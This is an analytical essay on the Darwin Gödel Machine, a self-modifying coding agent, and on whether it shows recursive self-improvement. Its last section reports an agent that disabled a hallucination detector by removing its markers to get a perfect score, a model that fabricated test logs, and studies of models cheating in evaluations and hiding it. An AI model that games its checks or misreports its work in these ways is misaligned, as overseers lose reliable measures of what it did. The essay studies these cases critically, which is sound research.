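# The Darwin Gödel Machine as evidence on open-ended recursive self-improvement

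## From the Gödel machine's proofs to the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a computer program that writes software and edits its own source code to get better at writing software. It is a coding agent, which combines a foundation model (a large pretrained model such as Claude or o3-mini) with a scaffold, the ordinary code (prompts, tools, workflow) that lets the model read, write and run programs. A run starts from one simple agent, the base agent, which produces a modified version of itself. The system scores this version on a benchmark and adds it to a growing archive, and any agent in the archive can become the next parent. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu, Cong Lu, Robert Lange and Jeff Clune, of the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, built the system in 2025.

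People cite the DGM because it ran and its scores went up. In the main experiment of *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. In this benchmark, an agent must fix real issues in Python repositories, and hidden tests check its fixes. The researchers present the result as a step toward AI that accelerates its own progress. This is a claim about recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself and thereby becomes better at making further improvements. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Sakana AI and SpaceX among those now talking about the idea, and adds that some startups market themselves as recursive self-improvement companies.

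### Good's argument and what it needs

The argument for runaway self-improvement long predates any system that could test it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Good reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

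The first inference is hard to fault, because the definition does the work: a machine that beats people at everything intellectual also beats them at designing machines. The explosion needs more. It needs three conditions:

1. The system can improve itself.
2. Improvement makes it better at improving.
3. The gains compound instead of shrinking.

The total improvement depends heavily on how each round's gain compares with the last. Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 units of ability and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The total approaches 20 but never exceeds it, however many rounds are run. If each gain is instead 1.1 times the last, the total reaches about 159 after ten rounds and about 11,600 after fifty, and growth keeps accelerating. Equal gains of 10, the borderline case, total 500 after fifty rounds.

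Gains can shrink even while a system gets better at improving itself. If each version is twice as good as the last at finding improvements, but the remaining improvements become four times as hard to find each round because the easy ones go first, then each round yields half as much as the one before. So showing that a system has become better at improving itself would not prove that an intelligence explosion will follow.

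Good's argument also starts from a machine that already surpasses people, whereas the DGM starts from an agent that fails four tasks in five. The DGM can therefore provide evidence about whether an agent's improvements make it better at improving itself at a modest level of ability, but not about whether anyone can build the machine Good defined.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber points out that Good proposed no algorithm. Schmidhuber's own attempts began with his 1987 diploma thesis, which applied genetic programming (evolving programs by variation and selection) to itself, so that programs would evolve better ways of evolving programs. From 1994 he worked on learners that could modify their own learning rules. The Gödel machine of 2003 is the most ambitious of his designs, and nobody has built a complete one. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical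 statements that refer to themselves.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer with a single life of T time steps. One part of its software acts on the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other part searches for proofs. Both sit in memory that the machine can overwrite, so it can change the proof searcher too.

The designer gives the machine a goal in the form of a utility function. In the typical case this is the reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

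u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the complete state of the machine, Env is the state of its surroundings, r is the reward at each step, and E is the expected value. The designer also supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the resources each computation uses, the utility function, and whatever the designer knows about the environment. The proof searcher can use these axioms to reason about the computer it runs on.

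The searcher generates pairs, each made up of a candidate program that would rewrite the software and a proof about that program. It goes on until a proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u(run the rewrite now) > u(leave the software alone and keep searching)

The rewrite runs only then. It may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. It may even replace the utility function, as long as the new one is provably better by the old one's standard.

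The right-hand side of the inequality is the value of continuing to search, which includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. If a far better rewrite lay a few steps ahead, waiting would be worth more than switching, and the target theorem would be false. Any rewrite that passes is therefore worth more than waiting for the alternatives the searcher might still produce. Schmidhuber calls this global optimality, to distinguish it from greedy search, which takes whatever looks best at the moment and can get stuck. The proof also covers future self-modification. Because utility is counted to the end of the machine's life, a change that sped up current work but ruined later rewrites would fail.

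This optimality is relative to the axioms, which must be consistent, and to the utility function and proof searcher that the designer chose. If the axioms misdescribe the world, the proof does not guarantee an improvement in practice. The theorem also does not guarantee progress, since it would still hold if the machine never found a proof. The theorem therefore strongly addresses the worry that an improvement might damage later improvement, but it does not show whether gains compound.

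Some target theorems have short proofs. Schmidhuber gives the example of an edit that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher and takes almost no time to carry out. One can prove that this edit is worth making without calculating either utility. The benefit of a useful change to a working AI system is rarely so easy to prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof, and the machine cannot make any improvement whose benefit is among them. Search time is another obstacle. The initial searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs according to their length, with shorter programs getting more. In a language of ten instructions, a program twenty instructions long would get a share of 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>, so the wait would be about 10<sup>20</sup> times the program's own running time. Schmidhuber hopes that early rewrites would reduce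 such factors.

The worst problem for anything built on a foundation model is that nobody has a set of axioms from which to derive what the model will do with, for example, a new tool. Zhang and colleagues take the case of a coding agent that gets an extra tool, such as one for running tests. The tool's effect depends on the model's training and on the task, even if it looks obviously helpful, and a tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another.

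Schmidhuber does not worry much about improvements that can't be proved, arguing that humans can't do much in those cases either. This seems wrong about engineering, where people often adopt changes because they test well. It also fits poorly with his own earlier work. His success-story algorithm of the 1990s let a learner modify its own learning rules, checked from time to time whether reward had come in faster since each change, and undid the changes that failed the check. The DGM resembles that algorithm more than it resembles the Gödel machine. However, the success-story algorithm judged a modification by everything that came after it, including its effect on later modifications, while the DGM scores each new agent on coding tasks soon after creating it.

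A proof-based agent also has trouble justifying a switch to a successor that acts only on proofs in the same formal system. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 as the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. To justify the switch, the agent would naturally try to prove that everything the successor proves is true. But a consistent system strong enough for this reasoning cannot prove that about itself, because it would then also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

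Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, analyzed the problem for an architecture very similar to the Gödel machine. One partial remedy is a sequence of formal systems, each strong enough to prove that the one below it is reliable. An agent that starts at the seventh level can justify only seven rewrites. Another construction allows unlimited rewrites, but only for a restricted class of statements. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketched results for agents that maximize expected utility instead of requiring proofs. The DGM does not face this obstacle because no parent has to prove anything about its child.

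### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang and colleagues drop the proof and run an experiment instead. Their base agent is plain on purpose. It has one prompt and two tools, a command line and an editor that can only show or overwrite whole files. From there the program goes through 80 iterations, each of which creates one new agent:

1. **Choose a parent.** The program draws an agent from the archive at random, with odds that favour high scores and few children.
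2. **Diagnose its failures.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's code, the log of a benchmark task that the parent failed, the attempted fix, and the hidden tests with their results. It picks one general improvement and writes it up as an issue of the kind that a human programmer might receive.
3. **Edit.** The parent gets this issue as a coding task. The code it has to change is its own, and the result is the child.
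4. **Screen.** The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, which show whether it can still edit a codebase. If it cannot, the program discards it, since it could never modify itself again.
5. **Score.** In the SWE-bench runs, children that pass attempt 50 more tasks, and the strongest go on to a larger set.
6. **Archive.** The child joins the archive with its score, whether it did better or worse than its parent.

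The editing step is self-referential because the meta agent, which modifies agents, is the same program as the agent being modified. A child with a better editor will use that editor when it becomes a parent.

The diagnosis is less self-referential than the system's name suggests, because o1, a model that no agent could alter, decided what to improve in the experiments. The paper's main text says that each parent analyzes its own evaluation logs, but an appendix explains that o1 does this because it reasoned better than the other models available at the time. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental barrier to letting the agent diagnose itself. o1 also saw the hidden tests, which could have led to hard-coded answers. The researchers instructed it to propose improvements that would work in any repository, and they found no hard-coded solutions when they inspected the logs and code changes by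 hand.

The odds of becoming a parent follow from a simple formula. Each agent has a weight,

weight = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10 × (score − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + working children)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the formula leaves out any agent with a perfect score. The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs steeply around a score of 0.5. The second shrinks as an agent accumulates children that can still edit code. Some values:

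| Score | No children | 1 child | 4 children | 9 children |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| 0.35 | 0.182 | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.018 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.050 |

An agent that solves half the tasks is more than ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves a fifth of them, if neither has children yet. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its selection weight is down to 0.050. The weaker agent, if it still has no children, has a weight of 0.047, so the program is then almost equally likely to pick either. No weight reaches zero, so even a poor agent may be picked.

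The formula depends on how many children a parent has, not how good they are. Two parents with the same score and nine children each get the same weight, even if one's children are excellent and the other's are poor. Children that lost the ability to edit code do not count, so producing them does not lower a parent's weight.

Zhang and colleagues call this way of choosing parents open-ended exploration. The search keeps many varied solutions, including weak ones, and branches from them instead of only from the best so far. This matters because a change may help only in later generations. A clumsy new tool can lower an agent's score, yet one of the agent's descendants may build something good on it. A search that always continued from the current best agent would have discarded the tool. The researchers call such finds stepping stones, and the "Darwin" in the system's name comes from the analogy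 with natural selection.

The term "open-ended" somewhat overstates what the algorithm does. Zhang and colleagues' description of the Darwinian principle behind the design includes keeping a new variant if it is interestingly new, but the archive admits any child that can edit code, without checking whether it is new in an interesting way. The benchmark also stays the same throughout. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is fixed, and suggest that a truly open-ended process would let the tasks evolve together with the agents.

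What an agent can edit is its scaffold: the prompts, the tools, the workflow, in short the Python repository that defines it. One typical change gave the editor the ability to view selected lines and replace a single string. Another had the agent make several attempts at a task and use a model to pick the best. The following stayed fixed throughout a run:

- the weights of the foundation model
- the o1 model and the prompt that diagnose failures
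- the rule for selecting parents
- the rule for admitting agents to the archive
- the benchmark

Python can express any computation, so an agent could in principle write a training script for a new foundation model. Zhang and colleagues leave this for future work because of the computing power it would require and the complexity it would add. Currently, every gain comes from better use of the same model. Schmidhuber stresses that the Gödel machine's optimality theorem depends on there being no unmodifiable software, whereas the DGM's agents cannot modify any part of its search procedure.

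### The guarantee that a test cannot give

Before a Gödel machine rewrites itself, it proves from its axioms that the rewrite is worth making. The proof covers the rest of the machine's lifetime, including every later rewrite that depends on this one. A benchmark score only measures how one agent did on certain tasks in one run, and a second run may give a different score because the underlying models are partly random.

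A program that passes its tests may still be incorrect, for reasons of logic as well as sample size. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, gives a small example in which a learner must discover a hidden yes-or-no rule about whole numbers written in binary. One candidate rule answers yes when exactly one of the last two digits is 1, and another answers yes when the third digit from the right is 1. The two rules agree on 3, 5 and 6 but disagree on 1. A tester who knows in advance what form the rule can take can choose inputs that identify it. But Lu proves that no algorithm can take any two yes-or-no programs and always return a finite list of inputs on which agreement would guarantee agreement everywhere. This does not limit how far a system can improve in practice, but it does mean that more testing will not necessarily give the certainty about a self-modifying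 program that a proof would have given.

Replacing proofs with tests gives up the guarantee about later rewrites, which is the loss that matters most for recursive self-improvement. The DGM's benchmarks test whether a child can fix bugs or solve programming exercises, not whether it will produce good children. Zhang and colleagues therefore rely on what they call a key assumption, that a higher score on coding benchmarks indicates better coding ability and hence a better ability to self-modify. They reason that self-modification is itself a coding task, carried out on the agent's own repository.

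The reasoning resembles Good's but has a weaker premise. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so he could infer that it would also be better at designing machines. A higher benchmark score shows only that an agent does better on average over a sample of tasks, and the sample doesn't include self-modification. An agent might get much better at repairing a web framework without getting better at redesigning agents. The inference is weaker still because o1 chooses what to change, so a better coding agent can only improve how well those changes are implemented.

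The experiments on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, require a stronger version of the assumption, because the agents ran on o3-mini when they were tested and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when they edited themselves.

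## What the controlled experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues ran the full DGM on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, then ran versions with one part removed. The full runs show how far the agents' scores rose. Testing the second of the three conditions, that better agents are also better at improving agents, requires comparing the full runs with the versions that had a part removed.

### The runs and their scores

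Each run produced 80 agents. On SWE-bench Verified, the agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) both to edit themselves and to attempt the tasks. On Polyglot, they used o3-mini for the tasks, for speed and to avoid Claude's rate limits. Sixty tasks cost about $350 on SWE-bench and about $5 on Polyglot.

To save money, the researchers scored agents in stages. On SWE-bench, an agent that solved over 40% of its first 60 tasks and ranked among the top two in the archive attempted another 140, for a total of 200. On Polyglot, an agent that solved over 40% of its first 10 tasks then attempted a set of 50.

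On SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks, against 20.0% for the base agent. On the 50 Polyglot tasks, the best agent scored 38.0% and the base agent 14.0%. Zhang and colleagues also ran both agents on the full Polyglot benchmark, where the gain was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The base agent scored about the same on both sets, but the best agent scored 7.3 points lower on the full set. This drop removes almost a third of the apparent gain, and one would expect it when a search selects the best agent by its score on those same 50 tasks.

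The SWE-bench result has no such check. The 50.0% is a score on the 200 tasks that the search used, not on the other 300 in the benchmark. Those 200 tasks also come from only three of the benchmark's twelve repositories: 153 from the web framework Django, 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx and 22 from the astronomy library Astropy, according to the task lists in the paper's appendix.

### What the agents changed, and what people had already built

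One change was the finer-grained editor, which can show selected lines and replace a single string instead of overwriting the whole file. Another was a check on each fix before the agent submits it. If the fix is empty or touches only test files, the program restores the repository, gives the model the reason the fix failed the check and tries again, up to three attempts in total. Later agents choose among several candidate fixes and use earlier attempts when making new ones.

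These are sensible changes, but human engineers had already made the most basic of them. Anthropic built a minimal scaffold for the same Claude model, with a prompt, a command-line tool and an editing tool. Its engineers tried several ways of editing files and found string replacement the most reliable. That scaffold scored 49% on the full benchmark. The DGM's search started from an agent that closely resembles this scaffold but cannot edit part of a file, and after 80 iterations it reached roughly the same score.

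Zhang and colleagues' own comparison is with OpenHands, then the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced. With the same Claude model, OpenHands solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks (and 53.0% of the full benchmark). Zhang and colleagues describe OpenHands as the product of painstaking human effort. Some of that effort was Anthropic's. *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), a blog post comparing OpenHands with Anthropic's agent, found that OpenHands kept Anthropic's prompt unchanged and added a system message. On Polyglot, the best DGM agent clearly beat Aider, a popular coding agent whose developers had tested it against the benchmark for over a year. But Zhang and colleagues allowed only one attempt, while Polyglot's usual rules allow a second after the agent sees test results.

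A program found these changes without a person choosing them, which is still notable and is all the first condition requires. But the 30 points are as much a recovery from a weak start as an advance, and they provide little evidence about how the search would do if good engineers had already tuned the starting point.

The scores are now out of date. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, puts the top SWE-bench Verified score on the vals.ai leaderboard at 97.00% in September 2026, and notes that vals.ai has archived the benchmark as saturated. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. The same model can score quite differently on the two benchmarks. *Vibe Coding* (2026), another review, lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% on Verified and 80.0% on Pro.

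Part of that difference may come from memorization. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in the tests or task description for 59.4% of them. It also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Its four examples of this are all among the DGM's 200 tasks. OpenAI did not test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these examples don't show that the DGM's model had memorized anything. If it had, both the base agent and the best agent would have benefited, so memorization would probably inflate their scores more than the gain between them.

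### Removing one part at a time

An ablation is an experiment that removes one component to see how much it contributed. Zhang and colleagues ran three:

- **Fixed meta agent.** The base agent does all the editing, however good its descendants become. The archive stays.
- **Always the best.** Agents edit themselves, but the program always picks the highest scorer as the next parent.
- **No archive.** Agents edit themselves, and the program always continues from the latest one that works.

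| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base agent, before any search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed meta agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The fixed meta agent matters most for recursive self-improvement because it removes only the self-reference from the search. Sakana AI's summary of the work, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, presents this comparison as experimental validation that the DGM's ability to modify its own code speeds up its learning, but the table shows a more modest effect. With a meta agent that never improved, the search still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench, which leaves at most 11 to credit to self-reference. On Polyglot it gained 14 of 24, which leaves at most 10. Most of the rise came from o1's suggestions, an unchanging editor, and selection among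 the results.

The no-archive run did badly on both benchmarks, but it is a weak test of open-ended exploration, which Zhang and colleagues take it to support. The run replaced each agent with its newest working child even when the child scored worse, so it would struggle whether or not keeping weak ancestors helps. The fairer comparison is with the version that always picks the best agent, which the full DGM beat by 10.3 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent also gives some support for exploration. Its ancestors at iterations 4 and 56 scored below their parents, and a strictly greedy search would have abandoned that line.

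Zhang and colleagues offer further evidence that self-editing produces better editors. In the full SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the new agents (about 41 of 80) could still edit code, compared with 32.5% (26 of 80) with the fixed meta agent. This is a very low bar, since the base agent could already edit code, and nearly half of the DGM's modifications produced an agent that could not.

Zhang and colleagues published the logs of their experiments, and Rong He (2026) used them in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* to compare each SWE-bench child with its parent on the tasks both had attempted. The average edit raised the score by 1.1 points in the full DGM and lowered it by 0.7 points with the fixed meta agent. Individual edits varied by about 7 points in either direction, so with 39 edits from the full DGM and 24 from the fixed meta agent, neither average is clearly different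 from zero. A typical edit in the full DGM repaired about seven tasks and broke about six.

Rong He did not find that the gain from an edit grew with the quality of the parent, as it should if better agents made better edits. The estimated slope of gain against parent quality was slightly negative, and the average gain fell by 2.1 points for every ten generations. This is the closest the DGM's own data come to a direct test of the second and third conditions, and the result supports neither. However, the analysis used few edits, and each agent was evaluated only once.

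Under the fixed meta agent, the share of working children fell from 42% in the first half of the SWE-bench run to 23% in the second, while under self-editing it rose from 43% to 55%. A plausible reading is that the agents' code diverged from the base agent's original code, and an editor that changed along with it produced working children more often. That would be a real but limited benefit of self-reference, because the share cannot exceed 100% and so can grow from 43% by a factor of about 2.3 at most. The no-archive run fits this reading less well, since its agents also edited themselves and only 32.5% of their children worked.

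### How much rests on single runs

Each SWE-bench figure in the table comes from one run. To see what scores chance could produce, Rong He simulated the search, assuming that edits help and harm equally on average. The simulated edits varied as much as those in the logs, and the simulation chose parents by the DGM's own rules. For the full DGM, the best agent scored 51% in the median simulated run and between 37% and 65% in 90% of runs, compared with a real score of 50%. For the fixed meta agent, the median was 44% and the 90% range was 31% to 59%, compared with a real score of 39%.

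Scores can therefore rise even if the average edit does not help. If half the edits help and half harm, a search that keeps the results and branches more often from the good ones will still reach higher scores. The simulation's settings come from the same runs it was meant to reproduce, so it does not prove that the DGM worked this way, but it shows that one run of each version is not enough to establish an 11-point effect.

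Picking the best of many noisy scores also biases the result upward. Rong He estimates that the noise in a single SWE-bench score has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. If 41 equally good agents each got one score with that much noise, the highest would on average be about 5 points too high. With 26 agents it would be about 4.6 points too high, so this bias inflates the winning score in both versions and explains very little of the gap between them. Scoring the leaders on 140 more tasks reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Not every version seems to have had that correction. A score on exactly 200 tasks is always a multiple of half a point, so the 39.7% for the version that always picks the best agent must come from a different number of tasks.

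The Polyglot evidence is stronger. Zhang and colleagues ran the full DGM three times on Polyglot, and it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The two ablations, a fixed meta agent (28.0%) and always picking the best agent (30.0%), scored more than four standard deviations below that mean, so chance is an unlikely explanation unless their scores vary much more from run to run. But all these scores come from the 50 tasks used for selection, on which the best DGM agent scored 7.3 points higher than on the full benchmark. The paper gives no full-benchmark scores for the ablations, so the size of the gap on new tasks is unknown.

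The versions also differed in cost. A DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the runs with a fixed meta agent and with no archive cost about $10,000 each. Part of the difference came from scoring the child agents that worked. Scoring each one on 60 tasks cost $350, so 41 of them cost about $14,000 and 26 about $9,000. For the price of one DGM run, one could run the fixed meta agent twice and keep the better result. Zhang and colleagues reply that a method that costs more but keeps improving is preferable to one that stagnates. The fixed meta agent's gains did taper off early, so more money might not have helped it much, though a comparison at equal cost would have settled this.

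### Hidden tests and transfer

The agents may also have learned the benchmark instead of learning to code, since o1 had access to the hidden tests and the search then evaluated agents partly on the same tasks. But Zhang and colleagues found no hard-coded solutions in their manual inspection, and they point out that the improvements carried over to other models and benchmarks.

Rong He used the logs to run a stronger test for leaked answers than manual inspection. Because the DGM drew the failed task for o1 at random from the parent's failures, He could compare how often the child solved that task with how often it solved the parent's other failures. If answers were leaking from the hidden tests into the agents, the child should have solved the chosen task more often. Over 145 modifications in six runs, children solved the chosen task 8.3% of the time and the other failed tasks 11.6% of the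 time. In the full DGM's SWE-bench run, none of the 23 children in the analysis solved the chosen task. A separate experiment showed that the method can detect targeted repair. A small model that rewrote its own instructions after seeing a failed question and its answer then solved that question 51.9% of the time, against 27.4% for its other failures.

The same result counts somewhat against the idea that the DGM learns from its mistakes. The diagnosis was supposed to turn a failure into a general improvement, which would probably help at least slightly more with the failure that prompted it. However, the test would miss an edit that helps every task equally, or a hint about how SWE-bench scores fixes in general, such as the rule against submitting changes only to test files.

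Transfer to other settings is the better check on such benchmark-wide habits. Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent from each benchmark with other models and on the other benchmark:

| Search ran on | Test | Model in the test | Base agent | Best agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
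| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent from the SWE-bench search transfers well. It scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as high as the 30.7% scored by the agent that the DGM had developed on Polyglot itself. This is hard to explain if the search had mostly fitted the agent to the quirks of SWE-bench. On SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored about three times as high as the base agent did with the same model. The base agent did no better with this newer model (19.0%) than with the older one (20.0%), which suggests that its crude scaffold limited both models.

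The agent from the Polyglot search transferred poorly. With either Claude model, it beat the base agent by little more than a point on Polyglot, and on SWE-bench it gained only 4.5 points. Zhang and colleagues interpret even the Polyglot results with Claude as a sign that the improvements generalize across models. It seems more likely that the search mainly fixed problems that o3-mini had with the base scaffold. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) raised the unmodified base agent's Polyglot score from 14.2% to 32.0%, slightly above the score reached with o3-mini after 80 iterations of self-modification.

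Within Polyglot, a search that used only Python tasks produced an agent that did about as well in the other languages as one from a search on all the languages. The improvements were therefore not tied to one programming language. But these transfer tests all measured how well agents solved coding tasks, not whether the best agent, given a new model or a new kind of task, was better than the base agent at producing improved descendants.

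## The case in which an agent gamed its evaluation

A benchmark score is evidence of improvement only if an agent can't raise it without getting better at the task. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues found an agent that raised its score without doing what the score was meant to measure, which they call objective hacking. Sakana AI's summary of the work conflates this case with an earlier one, in which the foundation model made up the results of a test run. Only the later case involved an agent whose code had changed to defeat a measurement.

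### The fabricated test log

When a coding agent's model wants to use a tool, it writes a request in a set format. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the output to the model's context, the text that the model reads before it writes its next reply. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the context grew very long and filled with earlier tool calls, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) tended to write out both the request and the output as plain text, and no tool ran. In the example they print, Claude wrote a log of six Django tests passing in 0.001 seconds. It then explained what each test had verified and wrote that the speed made sense because the tests only simulated the database program.

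A made-up log cannot raise the agent's score on SWE-bench, because the evaluation program itself runs the hidden tests that decide the score. Sakana AI counts this case as an instance of the DGM hacking its reward function, which is therefore inaccurate. The false log may even lower the score, because it stays in the context and the model later treats its changes as tested. This is a fault in the foundation model, whose weights the DGM cannot change, although a better scaffold might catch it.

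### The attempt to cure it

Zhang and colleagues then ran the DGM for 150 iterations with a new goal of reducing these fabrications. Each agent attempted only three SWE-bench tasks, because they reasoned that an agent that fabricates tool use on one task will probably do so on others. For each task, an agent earned up to one point for a log free of fabrications. If the log was clean, the agent could earn up to one more point for using tools in all its calls to Claude. The final score was the average over the three tasks and ranged from 0 to 2.

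The detector relied on markers that the agent's code wrote into the log whenever a tool really ran. If Claude imitated a tool call, it would copy the markers too, so a marker in Claude's own text showed that the call was fabricated. The researchers hid the detector's code from the agents and instructed them not to change the markers.

Agent 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest score in the run. Its ancestors first improved the logging of tool calls, which made fabrications easier to spot. They then tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool call from Claude's text when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues regard the result as a partial solution without objective hacking. Such a filter can keep a false result from affecting later steps, but it does not stop Claude from making things up.

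Agent 114, only two modifications away from the base agent, scored a perfect 2.0 without solving the problem. The second modification removed the markers used to detect fabrications and recorded tool calls in a different format. The detector then found no markers in Claude's text and reported no fabrications, whether or not there were any.

Zhang and colleagues connect the case to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They add that objective hacking occurred more often when the agents could see the detector's code, but they give no counts.

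### Why the edit needed no intent

A comment in the new code described the change as using a structured format instead of text markers. A programmer who knew nothing about the detector might well have approved the change as tidying up. It is therefore hard to tell whether any model was trying to defeat the detector. Gaming was more frequent when the models could see the detector, which suggests that they sometimes used that information. But agent 114's edit could also have been ordinary reformatting that happened to ignore an instruction.

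The search would reward the edit in either case, because it evaluates edits only by their score. Among 150 varied modifications, one that disables the detector scores as well as one that fixes the fault, and it may be much easier to write. In the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents excludes agents with perfect scores, so an agent that hid every fabrication could not have descendants. An agent that hid only some of them would still have improved its chances of being chosen.

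The experiment was vulnerable because the agents could edit the code that wrote the markers, which was in their own repository, even though they couldn't access the detector. SWE-bench's hidden tests don't have this weakness, since they run on the agent's fix instead of reading a log that the agent's code wrote. Agent 114's trick therefore casts little doubt on the 50% score in the main experiment. It does show that an agent can make the largest measured gain in a run without actually improving.

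How often this happens in the DGM is unknown. Zhang and colleagues document one example in detail, while Sakana AI writes that agents removed the markers "in some cases". Outsiders cannot tell how often it happened from the published logs, which, according to Rong He, cover six runs (the full DGM, the fixed meta agent and the version without an archive, each on both benchmarks) but not the hallucination run.

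Related work suggests that longer searches produce more gaming. An early version of *SpecBench* (2026), a study of reward hacking in coding agents, examined agents that optimized programs step by step against an easily computed proxy for quality. The share of optimizations that raised the proxy score without improving performance on the real task grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

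### What sandboxes and records can catch

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can affect, with strict time limits and limited network access. They monitored the code changes and did not use the agents for real development work. The archive stored each agent's ancestry and modifications, so the researchers could trace and undo any change.

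The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports "no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior". This is compatible with Sakana AI's statement that the DGM hacked its reward function, if harm means damage outside the experiment and malice requires intent. Agent 114 damaged only a measurement. But Sakana AI also writes that its reviews found modifications "focused solely on improving coding capabilities", which is hard to reconcile with its account of the missing markers a few paragraphs later. The paper uses "primarily" instead of "solely".

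The sandbox could not have prevented the edit, because everything the edit affected was inside it. The record of changes did help, and Sakana AI says it let the researchers catch such behaviour quickly. But this case was relatively easy to notice, because a perfect score is suspicious and agent 114 was only two modifications away from the base agent. A gamed score of 1.4 after forty modifications would have been much harder to notice.

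*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) tried to check such records automatically. An AI model, GPT 5.6 Luna, read the code changes in the DGM's main runs and looked for edits that broke an obligation, such as keeping accurate records or complete results. It reported 166 such edits, with at least one in 63.1% of iterations. About 30% of these edits were in code that records what happened, the kind of code that agent 114 changed. The final best agents contained an average of 3.5 of the reported problems, some of them from the first ten iterations.

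These figures should be treated with considerable caution. Wang and colleagues count an edit as tampering whatever the model intended and whether or not the agent's score benefited. In tests with planted examples, the auditor missed a quarter of the tampering and flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. If a modification contained ten harmless edits and each independently had that chance of a false alarm, the auditor would flag the modification 48% of the time. The real false-alarm rate may be lower, since the researchers had the harmless examples written to resemble tampering. Even so, the audit shows that a traceable history is hard to rely on, because someone has to recognize the evidence it preserves. GPT 5.6 Sol, the auditor with the best detection rate, still missed 13% of the planted cases.

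Code changes are at least better evidence than a model's own account of what it did. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, describes tests in which models had to solve hacking tasks within set rules. Every model tried to cheat in some runs. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI can often detect cheating through manual review and an AI monitor, but warns that these methods may become less effective as models grow more capable.

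Agents can also learn to cheat from a record if they read it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. The DGM is less exposed to this because a new agent inherits its parent's code and does not browse the archive. If agents could learn from the whole archive, cheating could spread this way.

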